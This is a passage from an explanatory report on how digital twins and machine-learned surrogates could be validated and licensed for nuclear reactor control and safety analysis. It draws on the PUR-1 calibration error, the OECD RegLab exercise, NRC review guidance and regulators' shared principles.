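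Running the networks on industrial hardware tests the delays and connections as well as the calculation. But the twin took the place of the reactor, so the result doesn't show how the controller would cope if the twin were wrong. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* has a broader test, with thousands of closed-loop runs on two different simulators. It rightly argues for judging a controller by the physical results of its actions rather than by how plausible its estimates look, but in this test those results still come from simulators.

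The choice of reward also matters in reinforcement learning. If the penalty is the size of the power error multiplied by its duration, an error of 10 per cent for one second receives the same penalty as an error of 1 per cent for ten seconds, even though only the larger error might trigger a shutdown.

Good control doesn't always require a learned model. Inspenet's *New nuclear microreactor controller achieves high energy autonomy* reports that a predictive controller based on traceable physics kept a simulated gas-cooled microreactor within 0.3 per cent of its target power. A learned controller would need a clear advantage, such as speed, to justify the extra work of checking it.

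### Running closer to the limits

A twin can also affect safety without sending commands. In the Collège de France slides, Gong argues that better estimates of a reactor's state can free up operating margin without relaxing safety. Operators normally stay some distance below a limit to allow for uncertainty, so less uncertainty would let them run closer to it.

Suppose the limit on local power is 100 units and the operator wants at least a 95 per cent chance of staying below it. If errors follow a bell curve, the estimated power must be at least 1.645 standard deviations below the limit. With a standard deviation of 5 units, the operator can run at up to an estimated 91.8 units. If a twin reduces the standard deviation to 2 units, the operator can run at up to 96.7 with the same 5 per cent risk.

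Gong's argument is correct if the uncertainty really is smaller. If the true standard deviation is still 5 units but the twin reports 2, the chance at 96.7 of exceeding the limit is about 26 per cent. An alarm may not sound, because every displayed value is acceptable.

An automatic shutdown system only partly protects the plant from a twin's error. Engineers choose its settings assuming that an accident starts within the plant's operating limits. If the reactor is already outside those limits when an accident starts, the fuel may get hotter than the safety analysis predicted, even if the system works as designed.

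### The protection system and its sensors

The consequences would be most serious if a twin helped to decide when to shut the reactor down. An overly favourable estimate could delay the shutdown, and an overly pessimistic one could cause an unnecessary shutdown. An independent conventional system does not rely on the twin, because it compares measurements with fixed settings. Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University* says that PUR-1 shuts down automatically if certain parameters exceed their limits. A licensing document published by the NRC adds that the control system has no operating bypasses, which are features that let staff switch off a protective function while a reactor is running.

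Independent software can't correct a wrong sensor, as PUR-1's history shows. The new neutron instruments that Purdue installed showed about a third of the true power, according to the Campus Alert Archive. Between October 2019 and September 2020, the reactor ran above its licensed limit of 12 kilowatts several times, and neither the operators nor the safety systems detected it. *Purdue University Reactor Number One* attributes the fault to errors in the calibration calculations and says that the NRC issued a notice of violation in February 2021.

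With that error, a shutdown set for 12 kilowatts would not have triggered until the true power reached about 36 kilowatts. According to the NRC-published document, PUR-1's formal safety limit is a fuel temperature, which nobody measures directly. An error in measured power would therefore also affect any judgement of how close the reactor was to that limit.

A power reading can be precise to a fraction of a watt and still be wrong by a factor of three. PUR-1's supervisor, True Miller, says in Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) that staff can now tell the power that precisely, compared with perhaps 5 per cent on the old analogue system.

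A twin might not have detected the fault either. Purdue's twin takes measured power as an input, and k_eff is 1 at any steady power, so the rod positions would have looked normal. Pool temperature would have been a better check, because at three times the displayed power the water warms about three times as fast as expected, apart from heat losses. The cross-check should use a different kind of measurement, since a second neutron detector calibrated with the same wrong calculation would repeat the error.

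Deliberately falsified readings pose a similar problem. Encryption can protect a reading on its way from the plant to the twin, but it can't correct one that was already wrong when it was sent. Ordinary faults can also corrupt data. Theos and colleagues found that the ultrasonic sensor for their testbed's rod sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects. They moved the sensor and averaged its readings to reduce noise. But averaging delays the signal, so a controller that uses the averaged readings will react slightly late.

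### Limits, physics checks and fallback

Hard limits on the controller's actions can contain an error before the protection system has to act. MAGNET's software, for example, rejected temperature settings outside a fixed range. Limiting the size of each control rod movement isn't enough, because 100 movements that each add 0.00001 of reactivity add 0.001 in total. A physical limit is stronger, because if a rod's total effect on reactivity is well below beta, no command to that rod alone can take a steady reactor to prompt critical. The rod could still raise the power too far, and it could add to reactivity from another source.

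Another safeguard is to check a learned model's proposals against physics. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which learned models propose actions, fixed rules reject any that break hard limits, and a validated physics model makes the decision. A human can override the result. The paper argues that a learned model's confidence should never be the final test of safety, because the model can be confident and wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

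That division of authority is sensible, but Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that built the system, and their strongest results come from airflow simulation and tracking objects in space. They say that several parts of the reactor version are still research targets. In a reactor twin, the physics check will also miss errors in the physics code if the learned model is a surrogate trained on that same code. The full code may also be too slow to check each action, as Purdue's combined flow and heat model would be.

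In the Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor and colleagues adapt, a simpler, verified fallback controller takes over from the advanced one as the system approaches the edge of its safe range. It must take over early enough to keep the system within that range. For example, if power is rising by 2 percentage points a second and the fallback needs three seconds to stop the rise, it must take over at least 6 points below the limit. Switching in time also depends on correct measurements of how close the system is to the limit.

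Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*, added a learned signal to a nuclear plant's PID controller and tested what happened when that signal failed. The combined controller performed well when the signal disappeared, but less well when it stuck at one value. In both cases the PID part kept the system stable and eventually returned it to a steady state. This supports keeping a conventional controller running rather than only in reserve. The failures were in the learned signal, so the tests don't show what would happen if the PID controller's own measurements were wrong.

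Manual control is a less reliable fallback when operators rarely practise it. Operators who work remotely may also be unable to take over. Stylianos Chatzidakis, who leads Purdue's work on the twin, suggests that staff hundreds or thousands of miles away could monitor several small reactors to save money. A fault in the reactors' shared software could require staff to control all of them manually at once, which they couldn't do if the connection failed. Each site would still need equipment that could shut its reactor down without the remote staff.

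### The RegLab exercise

In April 2026 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published the results of a practical exercise on these questions. Its International Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab) brought together regulators, plant licensees and technology specialists from several countries. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they examined a representative AI tool for detecting anomalies in live plant data. They prepared a mock case covering the tool's safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, then reviewed it over two workshops.

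Participants thought such a tool could detect problems earlier, improve safety margins and cut costs. They recommended independent checks of the data, records for tracing and auditing the data, and tight boundaries, a form of safety envelope, to keep the tool within the conditions it was trained on. These boundaries can stop a model's use at an unfamiliar power or temperature, but they would not catch a false reading within the permitted range. Participants also warned that staff might lose skills.

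The group also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. For this use, participants stressed diverse and redundant barriers, such as checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models, or using the AI only as a second opinion alongside conventional analysis. Diversity matters because identical copies of a program share its faults and can all give the same wrong answer.

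The report concluded that explainability alone is insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences. Experts reached this judgement from a mock case rather than a plant trial, but PUR-1's history supports it. Purdue's twin includes a tool that estimates how much each signal contributed to a model's output. If that tool had been running in 2020, it could have correctly traced a low power estimate to the neutron instruments without revealing that they showed only a third of the true power.

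## What would a regulator need in order to accept one?

The evidence a regulator needs depends on what the twin is for. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed the US rules in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Digital Twins* (2022). They expect little or no restriction on twins of equipment that isn't significant to safety. They also report that nuclear twins so far have only one-way data links, which limits the number of requirements. A twin would need much stronger evidence if it helped calculate safety limits, replaced scheduled tests of safety equipment or controlled the reactor. The US guidance on safety calculations is especially detailed, but it was written for physics codes.

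### How the NRC judges accident calculations

A plant's owner has to calculate how the plant would behave in a range of accidents. The NRC calls the complete method an *evaluation model*, which consists of one or more computer programs and their assumptions, input values and procedures. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes an acceptable way to develop and test such a model for accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand, according to a passage quoted in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020). NRC (2006) says the guide is for developers, while a matching section of the Standard Review Plan is for the agency's reviewers.

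That section, the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), doesn't bind applicants, but it shows in detail what reviewers look for. In outline, developers should:

1. Define the accident and the results that matter, such as the highest cladding temperature.
2. Rank the physical phenomena by how much they affect those results.
3. Test the models of important phenomena against experiments that isolate each one, then test the whole code against experiments in which several interact.
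4. Show that results from small test rigs apply to a full-size plant.
5. Estimate the uncertainty and show that it is smaller than the design margin.
6. Keep the model under a quality assurance programme.

*Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* points out that experts in this process have to judge which phenomena matter, which data apply and how to measure agreement. Those judgements will be harder for a learned model, because reviewers have decades of experience with physics codes and little with neural networks.

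### A learned formula inside a physics code

The NRC's review plan distinguishes field equations, which express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, from *closure relationships*. There are more unknowns than field equations, so a code also needs closure relationships to supply quantities such as the heat passing from a surface to the water. Many of these are formulas fitted to experiments, and they are valid over a much narrower range of conditions than the field equations. Reviewers check that the range covers the whole accident, especially when a formula comes directly from data with no physical reasoning behind it.

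A neural network that predicts critical heat flux is a formula of this kind. When Furlong and colleagues put theirs into CTF, the code still solved its own conservation equations, and the researchers could test the network against the same experiments as the lookup table. This is probably the easiest way to bring machine learning into safety analysis, because reviewers would be asking familiar questions.

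Defining the network's valid range would take more care. The review plan calls for a code to stop with an error message when an input is outside its acceptable range, or for an independent person to check. The code should also check combinations of inputs, because Furlong and colleagues' rod-bundle tests showed that checking each input separately isn't enough.

### A surrogate in place of the code

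A surrogate that replaces the whole code fits the process less well. Suppose a developer trains one to predict the highest cladding temperature from the size of a pipe break, the reactor's power and the delay before emergency pumps start. The review plan calls for a theory manual that sets out the field equations, the closure relationships and the method for solving them. The surrogate contains none of these. Its developer could document the original code and the training procedure instead, but under the plan a qualified engineer should also be able to understand the documents without asking the people who wrote them. If the surrogate is a neural network, a full list of its weights wouldn't show that engineer why it predicts a high temperature.

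Testing a surrogate is difficult for a similar reason. If boiling matters in an accident, reviewers expect the code to model it reasonably accurately and the developers to have tested that model in detail. A surrogate may have no separate boiling model to compare with experiments. Its developer would have to test the original code against the experiments, then show that the surrogate reproduces the code's results across the full range of the accident.

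Reviewers also compare all the important measured quantities with the calculation, because errors can cancel. The review plan describes a code that predicted peak cladding temperatures well as water refilled the core after a large pipe break, even though it got the amount of steam in the core wrong. If a surrogate returned only the temperature, reviewers couldn't detect such an error. Training it to predict the amount of steam as well would let them check for one, and would take little extra work because the original code calculates both.

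The plan rules out models whose unphysical predictions could lead someone to misread the results. Under it, reviewers also confirm that the numerical solution conserves mass, momentum and energy where these are important. Many surrogates are not built to guarantee conservation. Their developers could calculate the imbalance in each prediction and reject any prediction where it exceeds a set limit, provided the surrogate outputs the quantities needed for the calculation.

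### Whether the error fits within the margin

The combined uncertainty has to be less than the design margin, and a surrogate uses up some of that margin. Suppose the limit on cladding temperature is 1,200 °C and a code calculates a peak of 1,100 °C, with an uncertainty of 80 °C. The margin is 100 °C, so the code passes. A surrogate for the code adds an uncertainty of 50 °C. If the two errors are independent, the total is

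√(80² + 50²) ≈ 94 °C,

which still passes. If the surrogate tends to underestimate the temperature in the same accidents as the code, the errors can add up to 130 °C, and the surrogate fails. An applicant who wanted to use the smaller figure would need evidence that the errors are independent. That evidence would have to come from the most severe cases, where surrogates tend to flatten peaks.

Another option is to use the surrogate only where it seems reliable and run the original code everywhere else. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) tests this on a surrogate for MAAP, a code that simulates severe accidents. A screening rule accepted the surrogate's result in 202 of 550 scenarios and sent the other 348 to MAAP. The surrogate failed in 18 scenarios, all of them among the 348. Because none of the 202 accepted results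 failed, the failure rate for accepted results is below 1.47 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

A reviewer could use this kind of evidence, but "failure" here meant an R² below 0, which is worse than always predicting the average. By stricter engineering criteria, an average of 8.8 per cent of the accepted results were unsatisfactory over four training runs, compared with 21.3 per cent of all results without screening. Under the rule, MAAP also still had to calculate 63 per cent of the scenarios, so if they all take about equally long, the surrogate saves only 37 per cent of the computing time.

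### Live data and retraining

A twin's main attraction is that it learns from its own plant, but under the review plan, reviewers may consider calculations of real plant events only as supporting evidence. The exception is when the applicant shows that the plant's instruments recorded enough detail to test the code, but plant instruments usually don't. A twin could therefore match the plant's sensor readings for years and still need experiments to support its use in accident analysis.

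The plan also requires developers to run all tests on the frozen version they submitted for review. They must justify any test on another version case by case, because even a small change can affect results nobody expected it to. The South Korean test loop whose software replaced its own model 13 times in six short runs would have needed a new assessment after each replacement.

Frozen software can still use live data. For example, a Kalman filter can correct the estimate of the current coolant temperature without changing the surrogate's weights. Reviewers could then approve the surrogate and the correction method together, and test them on recorded plant data. In Lim, Pylorof and colleagues' molten salt twin, the filter also adjusts the surrogate's coefficients. This changes the model itself, so an applicant using this approach would at least have to set limits on the coefficients and test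 the model across the allowed range.

Reviewers can do less work for small changes to an approved model. They consider how new the change is, how complex the accident is, how cautious the model is overall and how much the plant has changed. If a developer corrects one heat-transfer formula, a few tests of that formula and a few of the rest of the code may be enough. This approach is hard to apply to a retrained network. Retraining can alter all the weights at once, leaving no part clearly unaffected, so the developer would probably have to repeat the full set of tests. Repeating them takes little computing time for a fast surrogate, as long as the test cases already exist.

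Quality assurance raises fewer questions of principle. The rules, in Appendix B of the NRC's main reactor licensing regulation, cover design control, document control, software testing and the correction of errors. For a learned model, these controls would need to cover the training data and the training program as well as the finished network. If someone later finds an error in the physics code, the developer has to correct it, rerun the affected training cases, retrain the surrogate and test it again.

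The simplest accidents would make the best first applications. The review plan gives the example of a pump trip in a pressurised water reactor, where only a few phenomena matter, such as friction and the inertia of the pump. Full-scale plant data may be good enough to test the model without a scaling analysis. By contrast, any model of a large pipe break needs extensive testing.

### What the NRC found in its own rules

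In June 2023 the NRC began to examine whether its rules could accommodate AI. The assessment, which Nuclear Engineering International attributes to the Southwest Research Institute, came out in October 2024 and covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC's summary is that the framework is "generally sufficient" but that some areas may need clearer guidance.

Those areas are not trivial. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports potential gaps in 71 guides, or up to one in seven of those examined. They fall into eight categories:

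- actions that the guides imply a person will carry out
- special computations
- testing before and during a plant's first operation that may omit AI
- conditions for people in the plant when it runs autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for critical applications
- support for radiation safety
- other matters, including training and the design of equipment for human use.

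Several items on this list apply directly to twins. For example, a surrogate used in a safety analysis is a special computation, and a twin that replaces a scheduled pump test affects periodic testing. A twin that controls a reactor could fall under most of the items.

The institute recommended new guidance on four subjects: the quality of training data, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. It also suggested that the NRC study other agencies' work and run a pilot programme. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to respond. In September 2025 it favoured forms of guidance ranging from an internal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. The four options it liked least included new rulemaking, making no changes, and relying on professional societies' AI standards. The assessment had found that those standards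 don't readily address the gaps.

Dennis argues that without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily judge whether an application is complete. For example, an applicant might spend a year testing a surrogate's average error, only to learn that reviewers wanted to know its largest underestimate. Dennis says that meeting before the formal application helps, but each meeting settles the question for only one applicant.

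Later NRC documents will use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence". The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026. Both terms refer to the same technologies, including simple ones such as a small surrogate model of a pump.

### A mock application

The most concrete guide to what reviewers would ask is an exercise by Argonne, Sandia National Laboratories and the NRC, described in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025). Argonne prepared a mock safety application for a tool that monitors the equipment for purifying liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility, and Sandia developed a way to evaluate the application.

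The tool resembles a digital twin in that its developers calibrate a physics model with data from the equipment. It treats any gap between the model's predictions and new measurements as a symptom of a fault, then combines the symptoms with prior probabilities to rank the possible faults, including sensor failures.

Sandia's evaluation has two steps. The first rates the tool on performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability, each on a four-level scale, to check whether it is ready for review. For performance, the bottom level means nobody knows how well the tool works, and the top level requires tests with its actual users and strong estimates of uncertainty. The second step examines how the tool affects the safety of the whole system. Vilim and colleagues warn that the best-performing AI model may not give the safest system.

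The reviewers asked how the developers had split their data between training and testing, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when a faulty sensor was removed. Many of their questions were about using the tool in the plant: how to set the alarm threshold, when to recalibrate, how to fit the tool into maintenance procedures, and how to choose the prior probabilities.

Reviewers need to know the prior probabilities behind a diagnosis as well as the tool's accuracy score. Suppose a symptom appears in 90 per cent of cases with a certain fault and 5 per cent of cases without it. If engineers initially put the chance of the fault at 1 per cent, seeing the symptom raises it to 15 per cent. If they start at 0.1 per cent, it rises to only 1.8 per cent. The same tool with the same measurements could therefore lead to an inspection at one plant and no action at another.

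Vilim and colleagues conclude that applicants would prepare better if they knew the criteria in advance, and that reviewers should look closely at how a tool will be used. They leave for future work the important problem of deriving the accuracy a tool needs from its effect on safety. Until someone does this, a reviewer can confirm that a twin's error is, say, 2 per cent but not know whether that is accurate enough.

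The team expected to publish its report in early 2026, and the NRC planned a research letter based on the exercise. The report was still a draft that March, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The agency's list of AI accomplishments, updated in November 2026, includes a workshop and a strategic plan but no tabletop report. Security research is also at an early stage. OrangeSlices AI's *NRC Targets AI and Nuclear Cybersecurity in New Small Business Solicitation* describes a planned contract to study how AI affects reactor cybersecurity and produce a research report to inform later guidance.

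### Precedents and approvals

The NRC has considered machine learning before. Dennis cites two earlier evaluations, agency document ML003734509 and contractor report NUREG/CR-6895, as useful for modern applications. Both concern software that monitors sensors, typically by comparing a sensor's reading with an estimate based on other signals. A growing difference between the two may mean the sensor needs recalibrating.

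This is a helpful precedent for a twin that checks instruments, such as the network that predicts detector readings in a boiling water reactor, but less so for one that estimates something no instrument measures. Technicians can remove a suspect sensor and test it against a standard, which shows whether the software was right, but they have no equivalent check on an estimated temperature at the centre of a fuel rod.

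The NRC's November 2026 pages on AI mention no approval of a learned twin for a safety-related use. The pages aren't a register of licensing decisions, so an approval could still exist in the documents for an individual plant. But they describe workshops and a mock application, so the agency would probably have mentioned an approval too.

Muhlheim and colleagues relay a suggestion from an NRC workshop that developers should first show that twins work on non-safety equipment. This would build experience at low risk, but it would be weaker evidence for accident analysis, because a good record on a turbine's cooling fans does little to show that twins can model a core that is losing water.

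### Principles from three regulators

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out a shared view from the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and acceptance by one regulator doesn't commit the others. A developer who wanted to sell a twin in all three countries might therefore need three reviews.

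The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. A tool that helps engineers design a safety system acts with little independence, so people have time to check its output, but an error they miss could be serious. An AI-optimised control or protection algorithm may leave no time for a check. In that case, either the algorithm has to work correctly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails.

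A twin used for a seemingly low-risk task, such as turbine maintenance, could also affect reactor safety, even if it doesn't interact with safety equipment. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip may shut down the reactor and put extra demand on its safety systems.

According to the regulators, no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and this is a basic obstacle to relying on AI itself. They also think testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Under the reasoning behind the 95/95 rule, developers would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The tests would also have to represent the conditions the system will meet in service, and nobody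 can guarantee that for rare accidents.

The regulators suggest getting assurance from the surrounding design instead. If conventional equipment restricts an AI system to safe outputs, an unexpected failure may have no serious consequences. Purdue's extra control rod applies a similar idea, since the twin's commands can't reach the reactor's own rods. The regulators also recommend the simplest suitable technology, which in some cases means not using AI. They think AI would be very hard to justify at present where a failure could have the most serious consequences.

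Two standards for digital safety systems, IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEC 60880, set requirements for the tools developers use to build software. The regulators see these as a possible starting point, though nuclear software standards generally predate the use of AI. The regulators propose that a plant owner list the standards that apply to a new tool, identify where its use of AI prevents compliance, and find another way to control the remaining risk. This is workable for a single tool, but different owners could end up with different lists.

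Later cooperation between the NRC and its French and German counterparts deals with language processing for tasks such as sorting reports of plant events. This work may help regulators find patterns in past incidents, but it doesn't address how to validate a digital twin.

### What changed in 2026

The NRC is also rewriting many of its general rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports on a 553-page proposal published in July. In October the agency finalised a separate rule that lets companies applying to build commercial reactors use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Staff guidance on the rule took effect on 23 November. The guidance is voluntary and covers only selected areas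 (Headwaters Wire, 2026, *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized*).

The demonstration rule could matter a great deal for twins of reactor designs that nobody has yet built. A demonstration reactor could provide measurements from a real chain reaction with the right fuel and coolant, and its owner could now use them in a commercial application.

The rule makes the data usable but not necessarily sufficient. If the commercial plant is larger than the demonstration reactor, the developer still has to show that the results apply at the new size. The demonstration reactor also needs enough instruments in the right places, and its builders have to choose them before they close the vessel. A company that hopes to license a twin later would benefit from choosing those sensors with validation in mind, including some whose readings the twin never receives.

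Faster licensing may also leave less time to examine unfamiliar methods. In a September letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the current reforms (not the same 71 as the guides with AI gaps). The committee supports efficient regulation but questions whether the agency has properly assessed the combined effect on safety. The letter isn't about AI, but the concern applies to it because a reviewer who has to judge a new reactor design, a new rule and a new kind of model at the same time has more chances to miss something.

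### Are the existing rules enough?

Those who think existing regulations are enough can point out that the NRC's process mostly specifies what an applicant must show and leaves the choice of method open. Reviewers already accept formulas fitted to data and ask about range, scale and uncertainty. Dennis said in February 2025 that the gap analysis had found the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence" (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). Muhlheim and colleagues likewise thought that guidance might be enough without new regulations. Guidance is also easier to revise than a regulation, which helps when the technology changes every few months.

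The three regulators themselves say that many conventional software checks may not measure all the errors in an AI system, and that earlier test results can quickly become out of date if the system keeps adapting. A rule that requires adequate testing is of limited use if nobody can define adequate testing.

Which view is right depends largely on the type of twin. The existing process can handle a learned formula inside a code, and probably a frozen surrogate with the original code as a backup. An applicant would have more work to do than for a conventional model, but would know which questions to answer. The process offers much less guidance for a twin that keeps retraining itself, or one whose output moves equipment within seconds. The projects built so far have mostly postponed this problem by keeping the twin away from safety functions.

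The working group's proposal to start with specific uses, such as online monitoring, is a more promising way to fill this gap than a new regulation for all AI. Guidance for one use can specify which errors matter, how large they may be, what data count as independent and which changes require a new review. A general regulation would not be enough by itself because it would have to cover both document searches and reactor control.
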